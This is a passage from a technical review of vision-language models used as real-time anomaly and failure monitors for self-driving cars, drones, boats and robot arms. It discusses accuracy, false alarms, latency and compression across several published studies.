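Sinha and colleagues returned to the CARLA driving scenes a year later with GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images and so needs no separate object detector. When GPT-4V answered immediately, it caught 97% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 27%. When it reasoned step by step first, it caught 89% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They reported that the original monitor caught 89% with a false-alarm rate of 26%.

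They also tried a method without explicit reasoning. A smaller language model, Mistral, turned each scene description into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program measured how close this was to the embeddings of normal scenes. Given correct descriptions, this caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. Much of the task may therefore require only comparing new descriptions with stored descriptions of normal driving. Such a detector can't determine whether an unfamiliar scene is dangerous, so Sinha and colleagues follow it with a language model that reasons.

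One of the researchers' checks shows how easily a simulation can overstate a monitor's accuracy. A version of the monitor that embedded the camera images directly with a model called CLIP caught 86% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. But the researchers had staged the anomalies along routes that the car also drove without them, so the detector's normal examples included the same backgrounds. When they took the normal examples only from routes that never passed an anomaly, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the detector flagged new streets as anomalies.

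*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) used real photographs, which avoid the simulator's artificial look. The 12 images showed situations in which driving systems had reportedly failed, including a truck carrying traffic lights, a traffic officer directing cars by hand, lines of road salt that looked like lane markings, and cyclists pictured in an advertisement on the back of a vehicle. OWL-ViT again described each scene, and four open language models gave their confidence that the scene was anomalous.

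Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave a confidence above 50% for 11 of the 12 images, Mixtral for 10, Nvidia's Nemotron for 9 and Qwen2.5 for 8. The models disagreed widely on individual scenes. For the truck, Llama and Mixtral gave 85%, while Nemotron gave 18% despite having 70 billion parameters. For the traffic officer, two models gave more than 80% and two gave 10% or less.

This is weak evidence that the models can detect anomalies. The test contained no normal scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have scored perfectly. The researchers had also given OWL-ViT phrases written for these 12 images, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". A description containing that phrase already identifies what is unusual about the scene, which is the hardest part of the task.

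*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* provides a better test. It evaluates more than 30 VLMs on real driving photographs, about half of them normal. When asked only whether the scene was anomalous, GPT-5 caught 77% of anomalies, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%. Claude Opus 4.1 caught only 38% of anomalies, though 95% of its alarms were correct. The models differed as much in how readily they raised an alarm as in how well they distinguished anomalous scenes from normal ones.

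Step-by-step questions again helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, caught 62% of anomalies when it received the single question, and 90% when it first described the road, the signs and barriers, the moving objects and the weather in turn, with only slightly more false alarms. The comparison may favour Gemini, because an experimental version of the same model had drafted the labels that two people then corrected. The label "anomaly" also covered bad weather and damaged roads, so these figures do not specifically measure detection of familiar objects in misleading combinations.

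Anomalies that depend on relationships between people may be much harder to detect. Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026), in *SENSE-VAD*, staged scenes in CARLA such as a child running away from a parent, each with a normal counterpart, and showed frames to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general VLM. When they asked whether anything was dangerous or unusual, the model answered yes for every frame, normal or not. When they asked what the car should do, its answers mentioned an anomaly for 64% of the anomalous frames and 81% of the normal ones. Larger models might do better, and using single frames is a severe limitation, since a still image hardly shows whether a child is running away from an adult or towards one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about elephants and billboards generalise to anomalies of this kind.

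### Comparing the scene with what the car did

All of these driving monitors evaluate only the scene, so they would flag the stop sign on a billboard even if the car sensibly drove past it. Adejumo and colleagues tried to fix this by evaluating a scene and an action together.

The researchers began with 112 scenarios, 42 of them based on documented incidents, and wrote an appropriate and an inappropriate action for each. In one, a charged fire hose lies across the road. The appropriate action is to stop, and the inappropriate one is to treat the hose as debris and drive over it. In another, a digital billboard shows a life-size car with glowing brake lights. The appropriate action is to drive on, and the inappropriate one is to brake. Cosmos 3, an Nvidia model that generates video, turned the descriptions into clips, most of them five seconds long. People checked each clip and rejected or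 regenerated the faulty ones. The main test used 235 clips from 15 families of scenarios.

In the first stage, the monitor, the general VLM Qwen3.8-27B, predicts the right action from video that ends 2.5 seconds before the clip does. In the second, it reads a sentence about the car's actual motion and uses a fixed rule to report an anomaly if that motion doesn't fit the prediction. A prediction of "continue" or "slow" fits a car that kept going or slowed down, "stop" fits a car that stopped or waited, and "wait" fits only a car that waited.

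In the first stage of the billboard stop sign scenario, for example, the VLM noticed that the red octagon was painted on an overhead billboard. It reasoned that nobody would mount a real stop sign above a free-flowing highway, and predicted "continue". In the second stage, it read that the car had slowed from about 45 miles an hour to a complete stop and stayed there. It raised an alarm because a full stop doesn't fit "continue". If the car had driven on, the same prediction would have produced no alarm.

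Compared with the same VLM judging the video directly, the two stages raised recall from 53.6% to 77.3% and lowered specificity, the share of normal clips not flagged, from 92.8% to 88.0%. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the first stage, because once the VLM had an acceptable prediction, it applied the rule correctly in 180 of 181 clips, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the same. The wording of the second stage also mattered. On a subset of 80 clips, the monitor was right 67 times when it read a sentence about the car's motion and 54 times when it received the raw speeds and headings with the same rule.

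The rule also helps explain why the variant with hand-marked cut-offs caught nearly all the needless reactions but fewer than half of the ignored hazards. A monitor that always predicted "continue" would flag every needless full stop and miss every car that drove through a hazard. Qwen was doing more than this, or it would also have flagged the cars that rightly stopped. But to catch an ignored hazard, it has to recognise that something odd-looking is dangerous. If it mistakes the fire hose for debris, as the car did, its prediction matches the car's action and it raises no alarm.

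Half of the two-stage monitor's 42 errors came from a single family of scenes, which showed a mural. The two-stage monitor was right in 10 of that family's 31 clips, and the direct verdict was right in 19. Because there were only 15 families, adding or removing one like this would noticeably change the overall result.

The two-stage monitor's gain over the direct verdict is probably real but hard to attribute, because the monitor combined a description of the car's motion, an explicit rule and a different order of reasoning. The researchers also chose part of the prompt, an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from depictions, after trying more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips. This instruction also raised the direct-verdict baseline's accuracy from 62% to 75%. But it gives away much of the answer to any scene with a billboard, and both methods would probably score lower on scenarios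 not used to tune the prompt.

### General models and driving-tuned models

Further training on driving could either sharpen or narrow the broad knowledge that a monitor is meant to contribute. Adejumo and colleagues compared eight models on 72 clips and found that the ranking depended on the task. The general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B correctly predicted the required action from the early part of the clip 31 times, while the smaller of two driving-tuned Cosmos 3 models did so 18 times. However, that Cosmos model was more accurate than Qwen when judging the whole video directly, at 74% against 60%.

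The same small Cosmos 3 model had generated the clips, so the second result may partly reflect an advantage in recognising what its own videos depict. The first result is more relevant to monitoring, since the required action has to be worked out before the outcome is known. Even so, 31 out of 72 is a low score.

The results of training on anomalies vary widely with the test. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* trained a small Qwen model on several thousand labelled photographs. The model's recall rose from 48% to 91%, with false alarms in about 3% of normal scenes, which beat every large general model in the paper. Adejumo and colleagues trained their monitor on some clips from each scenario family and tested it on other clips from the same families, where it reached 94% accuracy. But when they held out whole families, accuracy fell to about 73%, below the 82% that the monitor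 reached with no extra training.

This is probably because the training taught the model those particular kinds of scene. That is useful for anomalies engineers already know about, but a generalist monitor is supposed to handle the ones they don't, and the extra training made it worse at those. The test photographs may be less repetitive than the generated clips, but they came from the same collection as the training images, so they can't show whether the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar anomalies.

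Training on driving or robotics doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. Runwal and colleagues tested Cosmos-Reason1, an earlier Nvidia model tuned for robotics, on clips made for the British driving theory test. It caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal stretches of video. They also compressed the model to fit more easily on a car's computer. One compressed version had worked about as well as the alternative on still photographs, but on video it caught only 7 of the 66 hazards. A monitor evidently needs testing in the exact form in which it will run.

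### What staged scenes leave out

Staged tests contain far more anomalies than real roads do. In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched logs of 6.4 million miles of driving for rare and challenging situations. An automatic filter selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. The remaining miles include construction zones, animals on the road and cars cutting in, so semantic anomalies in the strict sense must be rarer still.

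Even if 0.03% of cases were anomalous and the car mishandled all of them, only about one in 520 alarms from Adejumo and colleagues' monitor would be real.

Unforeseen anomalies are harder to simulate, because researchers have to think of a scenario before they can stage it. Elhafsi and colleagues knew about the truck and the billboard when they wrote the phrases that OWL-ViT would search for, and their detector could only report things on that list. VLMs don't need such a list, but researchers still choose the scenes and often write the prompt with those scenes in mind. Even Waymo's search relied on criteria that engineers had written in advance. Incident reports help because they describe anomalies that researchers didn't have to invent, but those anomalies are no longer unforeseen once they have been reported.

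The generated clips also don't include a specialist driving system. A video model drew the car braking or driving on as instructed, so the clips can't show which scenes would fool a real system, or whether its mistakes would look like the scripted ones. A Cosmos 3 model estimated the motion data from the finished video, whereas a real car would measure its own speed. Nguyen and colleagues decided against using video generators for their own scenes because the results broke the laws of physics when several people interacted, and the generators would not depict children.

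Real sensors have problems that neither CARLA nor a video generator reproduces well, such as glare, dirt on the lens and heavy rain. These problems matter more if the monitor uses the same camera as the car, because one smear can then mislead both. Clean simulated images also don't show how much a monitor depends on familiar-looking input. CLIP's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% just because the car turned into simulated streets that the detector had not seen before.

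## Experiments with a time limit on the monitor

Most of the staged tests let the monitor take as long as it needed, which isn't possible on a moving machine. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robot policies, points out that the time spent diagnosing a problem may cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent.

### The timing condition

An alarm helps only if the machine can see the hazard, judge it and carry out the fallback before the fallback stops working. Let t_see be the time from the hazard's coming into view until the monitor receives a usable image of it, t_judge the monitor's latency and t_act the time that the fallback takes. If the fallback has to be complete within t_limit of the hazard's coming into view, then

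t_see + t_judge + t_act ≤ t_limit

Suppose a car travelling at 80 miles an hour can detect an obstacle 200 metres ahead and brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 91 metres to stop, which leaves 109 metres, or about 3 seconds, for seeing and judging. At 30 miles an hour it would have about 14 seconds. A monitor that gives its verdict in half a second is easily fast enough at either speed, but Adejumo and colleagues' reasoning monitor, which takes a median of 47 seconds, is too slow for both.

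Published latencies usually cover only t_judge. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which timed a small model for drones, notes that its figures exclude, among other things, camera exposure, sensor data transfer, and the response of the motors and airframe. In real-world trials of a robot navigation model, *SPAN-Nav* (2026) measured 190 milliseconds for the model's computation but 350 milliseconds end to end. The monitor's schedule adds more delay. If the monitor checks once every two seconds, almost two seconds can pass between a hazard appearing and the first check, and a rule that requires three alarms in a row adds another four seconds.

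### A fast stage that detects novelty

Sinha and colleagues designed their two-stage system, AESOP, around this condition. Like Waymo's driving software, AESOP has a fast and a slow component, but its slow component is a general language model that runs only after an alarm.

The fast stage is the comparison of embeddings that Sinha and colleagues also tried on the CARLA driving scenes. Before deployment, an object detector turns each normal observation into a short text, and an embedding model turns the text into a vector, e₁ to e_N. During operation, the same two models turn the current observation into a vector e_t. The detector then computes the cosine similarity between e_t and every stored vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The anomaly score is the highest similarity with its sign reversed, so that stranger observations score higher:

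s(e_t) = −max over i of (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖)

The alarm threshold τ is the smallest value that equals or exceeds the scores of a share α of the stored normal observations. Sinha and colleagues set it by scoring each stored vector against all the others, because comparing a vector with itself would always give −1. They mostly used α = 0.95 and averaged over the five most similar vectors instead of taking only the closest one.

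With this threshold, 5% of the robot's own normal record counts as anomalous. This rate is tolerable because an alarm only starts the slow stage, but it would not be if each alarm triggered an emergency landing.

### Keeping the escape routes open

In the slow stage, a language model reads the description of the scene and decides whether the anomaly matters. It returns 0 if the robot should carry on, or the number of one of the robot's escape options, such as landing in a field. This can take seconds, and a drone that kept flying in the meantime might be unable to reach the field by the time the answer arrived.

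AESOP's flight planner therefore plans for the delay. It works in short time steps and uses a model of the drone's motion, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the drone's state, such as its position and speed, and u_t is the control command. At every step it calculates a normal plan, u⁰, and a recovery plan, uⁱ, for each escape option i. Every recovery plan must end inside a *recovery region* Rᵢ, such as the alternative landing site, within T steps. The planner also imposes two rules:

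- The first command of the normal plan must equal the first command of every recovery plan, so that u⁰(t) = uⁱ(t). The drone therefore never makes a normal move that would rule out the escapes in its current plan.
- The recovery plans must be identical for the first K steps, so that uⁱ(t+k) = uʲ(t+k) for every pair of escapes and every k up to K. K is the longest time that the language model may take to answer.

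For example, if the drone can escape to a field on the left or a car park on the right, it is not allowed to turn towards either during the first K steps. After an alarm, it keeps both within reach while K counts down, which usually makes it descend and slow down. When the monitor's answer arrives, the drone either takes the chosen escape or resumes its task.

Sinha and colleagues prove that this procedure always keeps the drone within its physical and safety limits, with at least one escape available at every step, provided the planner can find a solution at the start. They also prove that if the language model chooses escape y after an alarm at time t_a, then x_t lies in R_y at every time t ≥ t_a + T + 1. The proof shows that the planner can take what remains of a valid plan and add a step inside the recovery region to get a valid plan for the next step.

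The guarantee assumes that the drone moves exactly as f predicts, that it can remain in a recovery region indefinitely once there, and that the language model always answers within K steps. It does not cover whether the fast stage detects the hazard or whether the language model chooses well, so a drone could follow the procedure perfectly and still land on the wrong roof.

### How fast and how accurate each stage was

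Sinha and colleagues timed the parts of the system on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots, and sent the GPT queries over the internet. The table combines these times with accuracy figures from two other tests. In the first, the embedding models used correct descriptions of the objects in simulated driving scenes to judge whether the scenes were anomalous. In the second, the GPT models read about unusual situations facing an air taxi and judged whether they were dangerous, so a false alarm means that a model called a harmless anomaly dangerous.

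| Model | Question | Mean time | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, 110 million parameters | Is this new? | 0.028 s | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Is this new? | 0.32 s | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning | Is this dangerous? | 3.1 s | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | Is this dangerous? | 18.9 s | 89% | 10% |

Each stage has its own tradeoff between speed and accuracy. MPNet did well in tests with at most three objects in a scene, but its accuracy fell in the more crowded driving scenes. Small models were also much worse at the second question, whether an anomaly is dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 flagged 52% of the dangerous anomalies and 46% of the harmless ones, which is close to guessing.

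The slow stage checks only what the fast stage flags, so the system misses any anomaly that either stage misses. If the rates in the table held in a single system and the errors were independent, MPNet followed by GPT-4 would catch 61% of dangerous anomalies, and Mistral followed by GPT-4 would catch 85%, but false alarms on normal scenes would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. In Agia, either the fast or the slow monitor can raise the alarm on its own. In one set of robot trials, this arrangement caught every failure but had a 13% false-alarm rate. It suits a robot arm that can pause with little disruption, while AESOP's arrangement is better for a machine that a false alarm would seriously disrupt.

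The fast stage also depends on how well the stored observations cover normal operation. On unfamiliar streets, the image-based detector's false-alarm rate rose to 57%. Mistral's rose only from 5% to 19%, probably because a text description omits most of what makes a new street look different.

### Testing the escape plans

The test of the whole system used 500 simulated drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the landing site chosen by the language model in all 500. A planner that kept recovery plans ready but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23%, because the available escapes changed as it flew on waiting for the answer. A planner that looked for an escape only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

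The comparison shows that ignoring the delay leads to worse results. The 100% figure is less informative, because the simulation satisfied the assumptions of the proof. Sinha and colleagues assumed that the answer would take at most 1.5 seconds, a figure from earlier work with GPT-4, but they measured almost 19 seconds for GPT-4 with reasoning. AESOP can in principle allow for a 19-second delay by planning further ahead, but the drone would cover 47 metres in that time at 2.5 metres a second, its average speed in one simulated flight. In practice the drone would probably have to hover while it waited for the answer, and a car on a freeway can't safely stop to wait.

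The researchers also flew a real drone with a downward-facing camera. It had to land on a red box among clutter such as a football and a drill, and it could escape by landing on a blue box or hovering in a holding zone. The slow stage used GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was the better judge. To choose K, the researchers sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and used the time within which 95% of the answers arrived, which was 4.3 seconds.

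When nothing unusual was in view, the drone landed on the red box. If another drone was already there, it diverted to the blue box, and if both boxes were occupied by drones, it went to the holding zone. The fast stage had encountered drones on the ground before, so it was reacting to their position on the landing site. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor also triggered the fast stage. The drone slowed until the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, then landed.

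These flights show that the system can work on real hardware, but there were too few to give an error rate. The guarantee also relies on assumptions that do not always hold. One answer in 20 is expected to arrive after the 4.3-second limit, although none did during the flights. As the drone came down on the blue box, air pushed back from the surface lifted it, an effect that the planner's model of its motion did not include. This caused only a small hop because the drone was moving at less than 1 metre a second.

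### Slower machines can wait longer

A harbour boat has a much larger t_limit than a car. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's design to a small self-driving boat. Until a remote operator takes over, a VLM processes a camera image with numbered routes drawn on the water and either picks a route or makes the boat hold its position.

One experiment tested general models on 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a person in the water, a warning sign or the flag that marks divers below. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for naming the hazard, explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible response. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 in 59 seconds. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra 53 seconds improved the answers little, if at all. Most of the worst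 answers concerned diver flags and people in the water, which were small in the image. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help if the model never detected the flag.

Choosing a specific route was harder than describing the danger. The best setting, GPT-5 with little reasoning, took 16 seconds and picked a route that most human raters accepted in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position.

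In five runs on the water with a diver flag, the model took about 30 seconds to choose. A boat covers 15 metres in that time at one knot, the cautious speed that Christensen and colleagues assumed in a simulation. Operators of highly automated inland vessels may need more than 20 seconds to take control, so the model's delay is roughly comparable, but the researchers still call it the main limitation. They raised the alarm by hand in these runs, so the runs did not test whether the fast stage would have noticed the flag.

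### Doing the slow reasoning in advance

Another way to meet the time limit is to run the large model before anything goes wrong. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, did this with a successor to AESOP. During normal flight, a VLM looks for possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds, and a reasoning model lists general kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes 4 to 16 seconds. The drone stores the results. After an alarm, it only has to compare nearby objects with the stored dangers, which takes 0.011 seconds, and plan a path around them, which takes 1.3 seconds.

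On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of this comparison averaged 90% accuracy over safe and dangerous descriptions. It could tell a ladder from a person standing on one. Asking OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini about each description on the spot gave 87%. With two other embedding models, the comparison reached only 73% and 66%, so its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. The stored landing places can also go out of date, for instance if a crowd gathers on one.

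In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the large model from the car. A VLM labelled every tenth frame of simulated drives as safe or unsafe under three rules: yield to emergency vehicles, follow temporary lanes through roadworks and stop for school buses. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels. The classifier takes 9.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.9 seconds for GPT-5-mini over the internet. On scenes like those in its training data, it classified 90% of frames correctly, compared with 94% for GPT-5-mini. In half an hour of normal simulated driving, it flagged 8.3% of frames as unsafe, or 1.0% after a filter suppressed brief fluctuations in its score.

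The classifier is a good way to enforce rules that engineers already know they need. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on different-looking scenes that involved the same rules, and its accuracy fell only to 81%, close to GPT-5-mini's 85%. But its training covered neither traffic lights carried as freight nor pictures of stop signs, so there is no reason to expect it to recognise them.

### Fitting a large model into half a second

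Runwal and colleagues tried to make the large model itself fast enough. They propose a "semantic observer", a VLM that runs once or twice a second beside a car's normal driving system and hands control to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. It can be much slower than the main control loop because it doesn't steer. They argue that half a second is acceptable because semantic anomalies develop over seconds.

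Their model, Cosmos-Reason1, has 7 billion parameters. Without optimisation, it took about 25 seconds per frame on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. They cut this to about 0.5 seconds by compressing the model's weights, limiting its answer to a word or so, and using FlashAttention2, which computes the network's attention step while moving less data in memory.

The paper describes compression as one of the main reasons for the speed-up, but its measurements suggest that compression contributed little. With the other optimisations in place, the uncompressed model took 0.485 seconds on video. A version with 8-bit weights was slower, at 0.787 seconds, and one with 4-bit weights was only slightly faster, at 0.436 seconds. On this card, the main benefit of compression is lower memory use.

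In the video test, the model judged 5-second clips of five frames each, with a new clip starting every two seconds. A hazard could therefore go unseen by the model for almost two seconds. With the half second needed for a verdict, the delay could use up most of the 3 seconds available to the car in the highway example.

The reported accuracy depends strongly on the dataset:

| Test | Version | Share of cases with an anomaly | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
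|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,162 photographs of damaged and undamaged roads | 4-bit | 79% | 83% | 47% | 38% |
| 246 stretches of driving-test video | Uncompressed | 27% | 38% | 77% | 47% |
| The same video | 8-bit | 27% | 38% | 76% | 45% |
| The same video | 4-bit | 27% | 28% | 11% | 10% |

Runwal and colleagues conclude that the system meets their goal of at least 80% precision, but this conclusion rests on the photograph test, where flagging images at random would give 79%. The photographs also show cracks and potholes, which are not semantic anomalies. In the more relevant video test, even the uncompressed model falls well short of both the precision goal and the 90% recall goal. The researchers accept that the system must not be the only safety layer, and they have not yet tested it on a car.

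To reduce false alarms, they suggest acting only after several detections in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would lower the uncompressed model's false-alarm rate from 47% to 10%. It would also lower recall from 77% to 46% and, at two checks a second, add a second of delay.

### What four-bit compression removed

Compression of this kind, called *quantisation*, stores each of the network's weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with tens of thousands for an ordinary 16-bit weight. The software scales those 16 values to suit each group of weights. The version that matched the 8-bit one on photographs, but whose recall fell to 10.6% on video, used a 4-bit format called NF4.

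The 4-bit model flagged 10.6% of the hazardous stretches and 10% of the normal ones, so its alarms carried almost no information. Compression had made the model worse at telling hazardous stretches from normal ones, as well as more reluctant to say "anomaly". Under the standard model of signal detection, an equally reluctant monitor that could still distinguish hazards as well as the uncompressed version would have caught about a third of them.

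Runwal and colleagues do not establish why the 4-bit model did badly on video. Small rounding errors may build up over successive frames. *MorphoQuant* (2026), which proposes a quantisation method for models that handle several media, gives this as the reason that quantisation usually harms performance on video most. Another possibility is the short prompt used in the video test. On photographs, the 4-bit model reached 47% recall only with a long, structured prompt, and a shortened one cut this to 6%. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-bit model also did badly on photographs with the shortened prompt and still caught 76% of the hazards on video. Running the 4-bit model on the same video with the long prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

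Four-bit weights don't always ruin a model that works from video. In *EdgeVLN*, Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) compressed an 8-billion-parameter model that guides a robot through buildings by following written instructions. It succeeded in 57.7% of 1,839 simulated episodes with 16-bit weights and 57.2% with 4-bit (NF4) weights. Only 2-bit weights did serious damage, lowering success to 46.0%. Jonna and colleagues left the attention weights at 16 bits, whereas Runwal and colleagues describe compressing theirs, which may also help explain the difference. The *EdgeVLN* model was also tested on navigation, the task it was trained for. A monitor has to recognise things its developers never trained it on, and that knowledge may be easier to lose without anyone noticing, because a standard test of the compressed model would not cover it.

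### Timings on robots in 2026

Compression matters more on a robot's own computer, where memory is scarce. The uncompressed navigation model did not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory on Jonna and colleagues' small Jetson board, which had to keep reloading part of the model from storage and took 14 seconds per step. A 4-bit version with suitable software took 0.67 seconds, but another 4-bit version took 21 seconds because its software was slow to convert the weights back. They measured these times by replaying recorded images to a stationary robot.

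*SPAN-Nav* tested its 8-billion-parameter model on a moving robot. The robot completed 7 of 10 trials of one navigation task when the model ran on a remote graphics card, and 2 of 10 when the same model ran on the robot's own computer. With an 8-bit version, it completed 1 of 10. Slow computation probably caused the drop from 7 to 2, since the model was unchanged. A newer on-board computer, the Jetson AGX Thor, ran a 4-bit version in 0.15 seconds, but the researchers had no robot equipped with one.

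The delay also depends heavily on how much the model writes, because it produces its answer one token at a time. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of cooperating robots, a language model with 4 billion parameters took an average of 12.4 seconds per call on a Jetson AGX Orin. It wrote about 335 tokens per call at 27 tokens a second, which accounts for nearly all of the delay. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes a VLM that warns human drivers and takes 0.18 seconds per judgement on an RTX 5090. It writes a short assessment and then chooses between staying silent, observing and alerting. The system usually has to observe before it may alert, which adds some delay but reduces false alarms.

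Short answers save time but leave little room for reasoning, which is part of what made the slow stage useful. When GPT-4 had to answer Sinha and colleagues' questions about danger immediately, its recall was 65%, compared with 89% when it reasoned first. Faster reasoning may recover some of the time. *FlashDrive* (2026) raised the speed of a 10-billion-parameter driving model that reasons before it acts from 1.4 to 6.6 decisions a second on one graphics card, partly by letting a small model draft several words of the reasoning at once for the large one to check. This works well because reasoning about ordinary driving is predictable. A monitor's reasoning about a scene that nobody has seen before is probably less predictable, so the large model would reject more of the draft and the method would save the least time in the scenes where the monitor is most needed.

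## Benchmarks on recorded robot trials

Robot arms fail far more often than cars, and laboratories routinely film them, so researchers can test monitors on real failures rather than staged ones. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gave 13 VLM-based models an instruction and a recording of a robot's finished attempt, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the robot had done what the instruction required. The best model was wrong about one time in four.

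### What FailBench contains

FailBench has 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 failed. They come from 14 public collections, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. Older benchmarks each came from a single collection effort, and in most, researchers created the failures, for instance by altering a successful movement or pairing a recording with the wrong instruction. A model can do well on such a test by learning to recognise the alteration. In FailBench, 75% of the failures happened while a robot policy or a human operator was trying to succeed. In a typical one, a peg stops just short of its hole.

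Navasardyan and colleagues score the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of successes that the model correctly passes:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A model that always answers "failure" has perfect recall and a 100% false-alarm rate, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as a coin toss. Plain accuracy can hide this when most attempts are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On 60 FailBench attempts from the same source, it caught all 30 failures but also flagged 28 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

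| Model | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | On assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
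| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Every general model except the smallest beat all five failure detectors. None of the 13 models tested was among the strongest general models by late 2026, so stronger models could score above 0.77.

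### Misses and false alarms

Two models with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. The overlap between models' errors gives a rough way to separate misses from false alarms. RoboFAC-7B called almost every attempt a failure, so nearly all its errors were false alarms on successful attempts, and any error another model shares with it is probably a false alarm too. RoboFAC and Gemini were both wrong on 11% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong. For RoboFAC and Gemma, the figure was 28%.

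These overlaps and the models' overall scores imply that Gemini missed about 36% of failures and raised false alarms on about 16% of successes. Gemma missed fewer failures, about 15%, but raised false alarms on about a third of successes. Gemma also caught more failures in a set of 30 scripted kitchen failures, 73% compared with Gemini's 40%.

If a robot failed one attempt in ten, about 31% of Gemini's alarms and 22% of Gemma's would be real. Those shares are far higher than the one in hundreds calculated for driving, mainly because the robot fails much more often.

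Navasardyan and colleagues describe a bias towards answering "success" when the evidence is unclear. They found that Gemma's written reasoning often mentioned a problem, but Gemma still judged the attempt a success. In one trial, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stayed empty for the rest of the video, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. The researchers caution that they read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol. The estimate above suggests that Gemma's errors were more often false alarms than missed failures, so the bias may apply mainly to certain kinds of scene.

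### Which failures a general model can see

The models did best when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved and where. In one collection of deliberate mistakes, Gemma reached 0.95. They did worst on assembly, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, and no model scored above 0.60. The researchers got the impression from the errors they inspected that models usually detect when a robot handles the wrong object but often miss a slipped grasp or a gripper that has closed on nothing.

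This fits the broader pattern in which general models identify objects well but judge contact poorly. Low resolution may be part of the problem, because the decisive detail can occupy a few dozen pixels. When Gemini first selected the relevant region and then judged a video cropped to it, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly tasks, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

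More reasoning is unlikely to fix the errors. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before wrong answers and 1,464 before right ones, although harder cases may have caused both the extra length and the errors. Touch data might help more, but the benchmark gives the models only images and the instruction, even though four of the collections include force or sound recordings.

### Why training on failures made the models worse

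The general models at the top of the table are newer or larger than most of the failure detectors, which could explain the ranking. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore also tested the general model that each detector was built from, with the same prompt and settings.

| Failure detector | Its score | Score of the model it was built from |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
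| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five detectors scored lower after the extra training, though two of the differences are too small to matter. The researchers think the training taught the detectors about one collection of data and made them worse on others. Guardian is the clearest example. It scored 0.74 and 0.85 on the two collections released with it, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 for its base model. On the other eleven, it averaged 0.60 and the base model 0.64. Each developer had typically used one set of robots, camera positions and ways of producing failures, and a detector can learn to recognize those instead of failure itself.

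The extra training helps mainly on familiar kinds of cases, as with Adejumo and colleagues' driving monitor. For unfamiliar failures, the strongest general model available is usually the better choice.

### Sentinel: dividing the work

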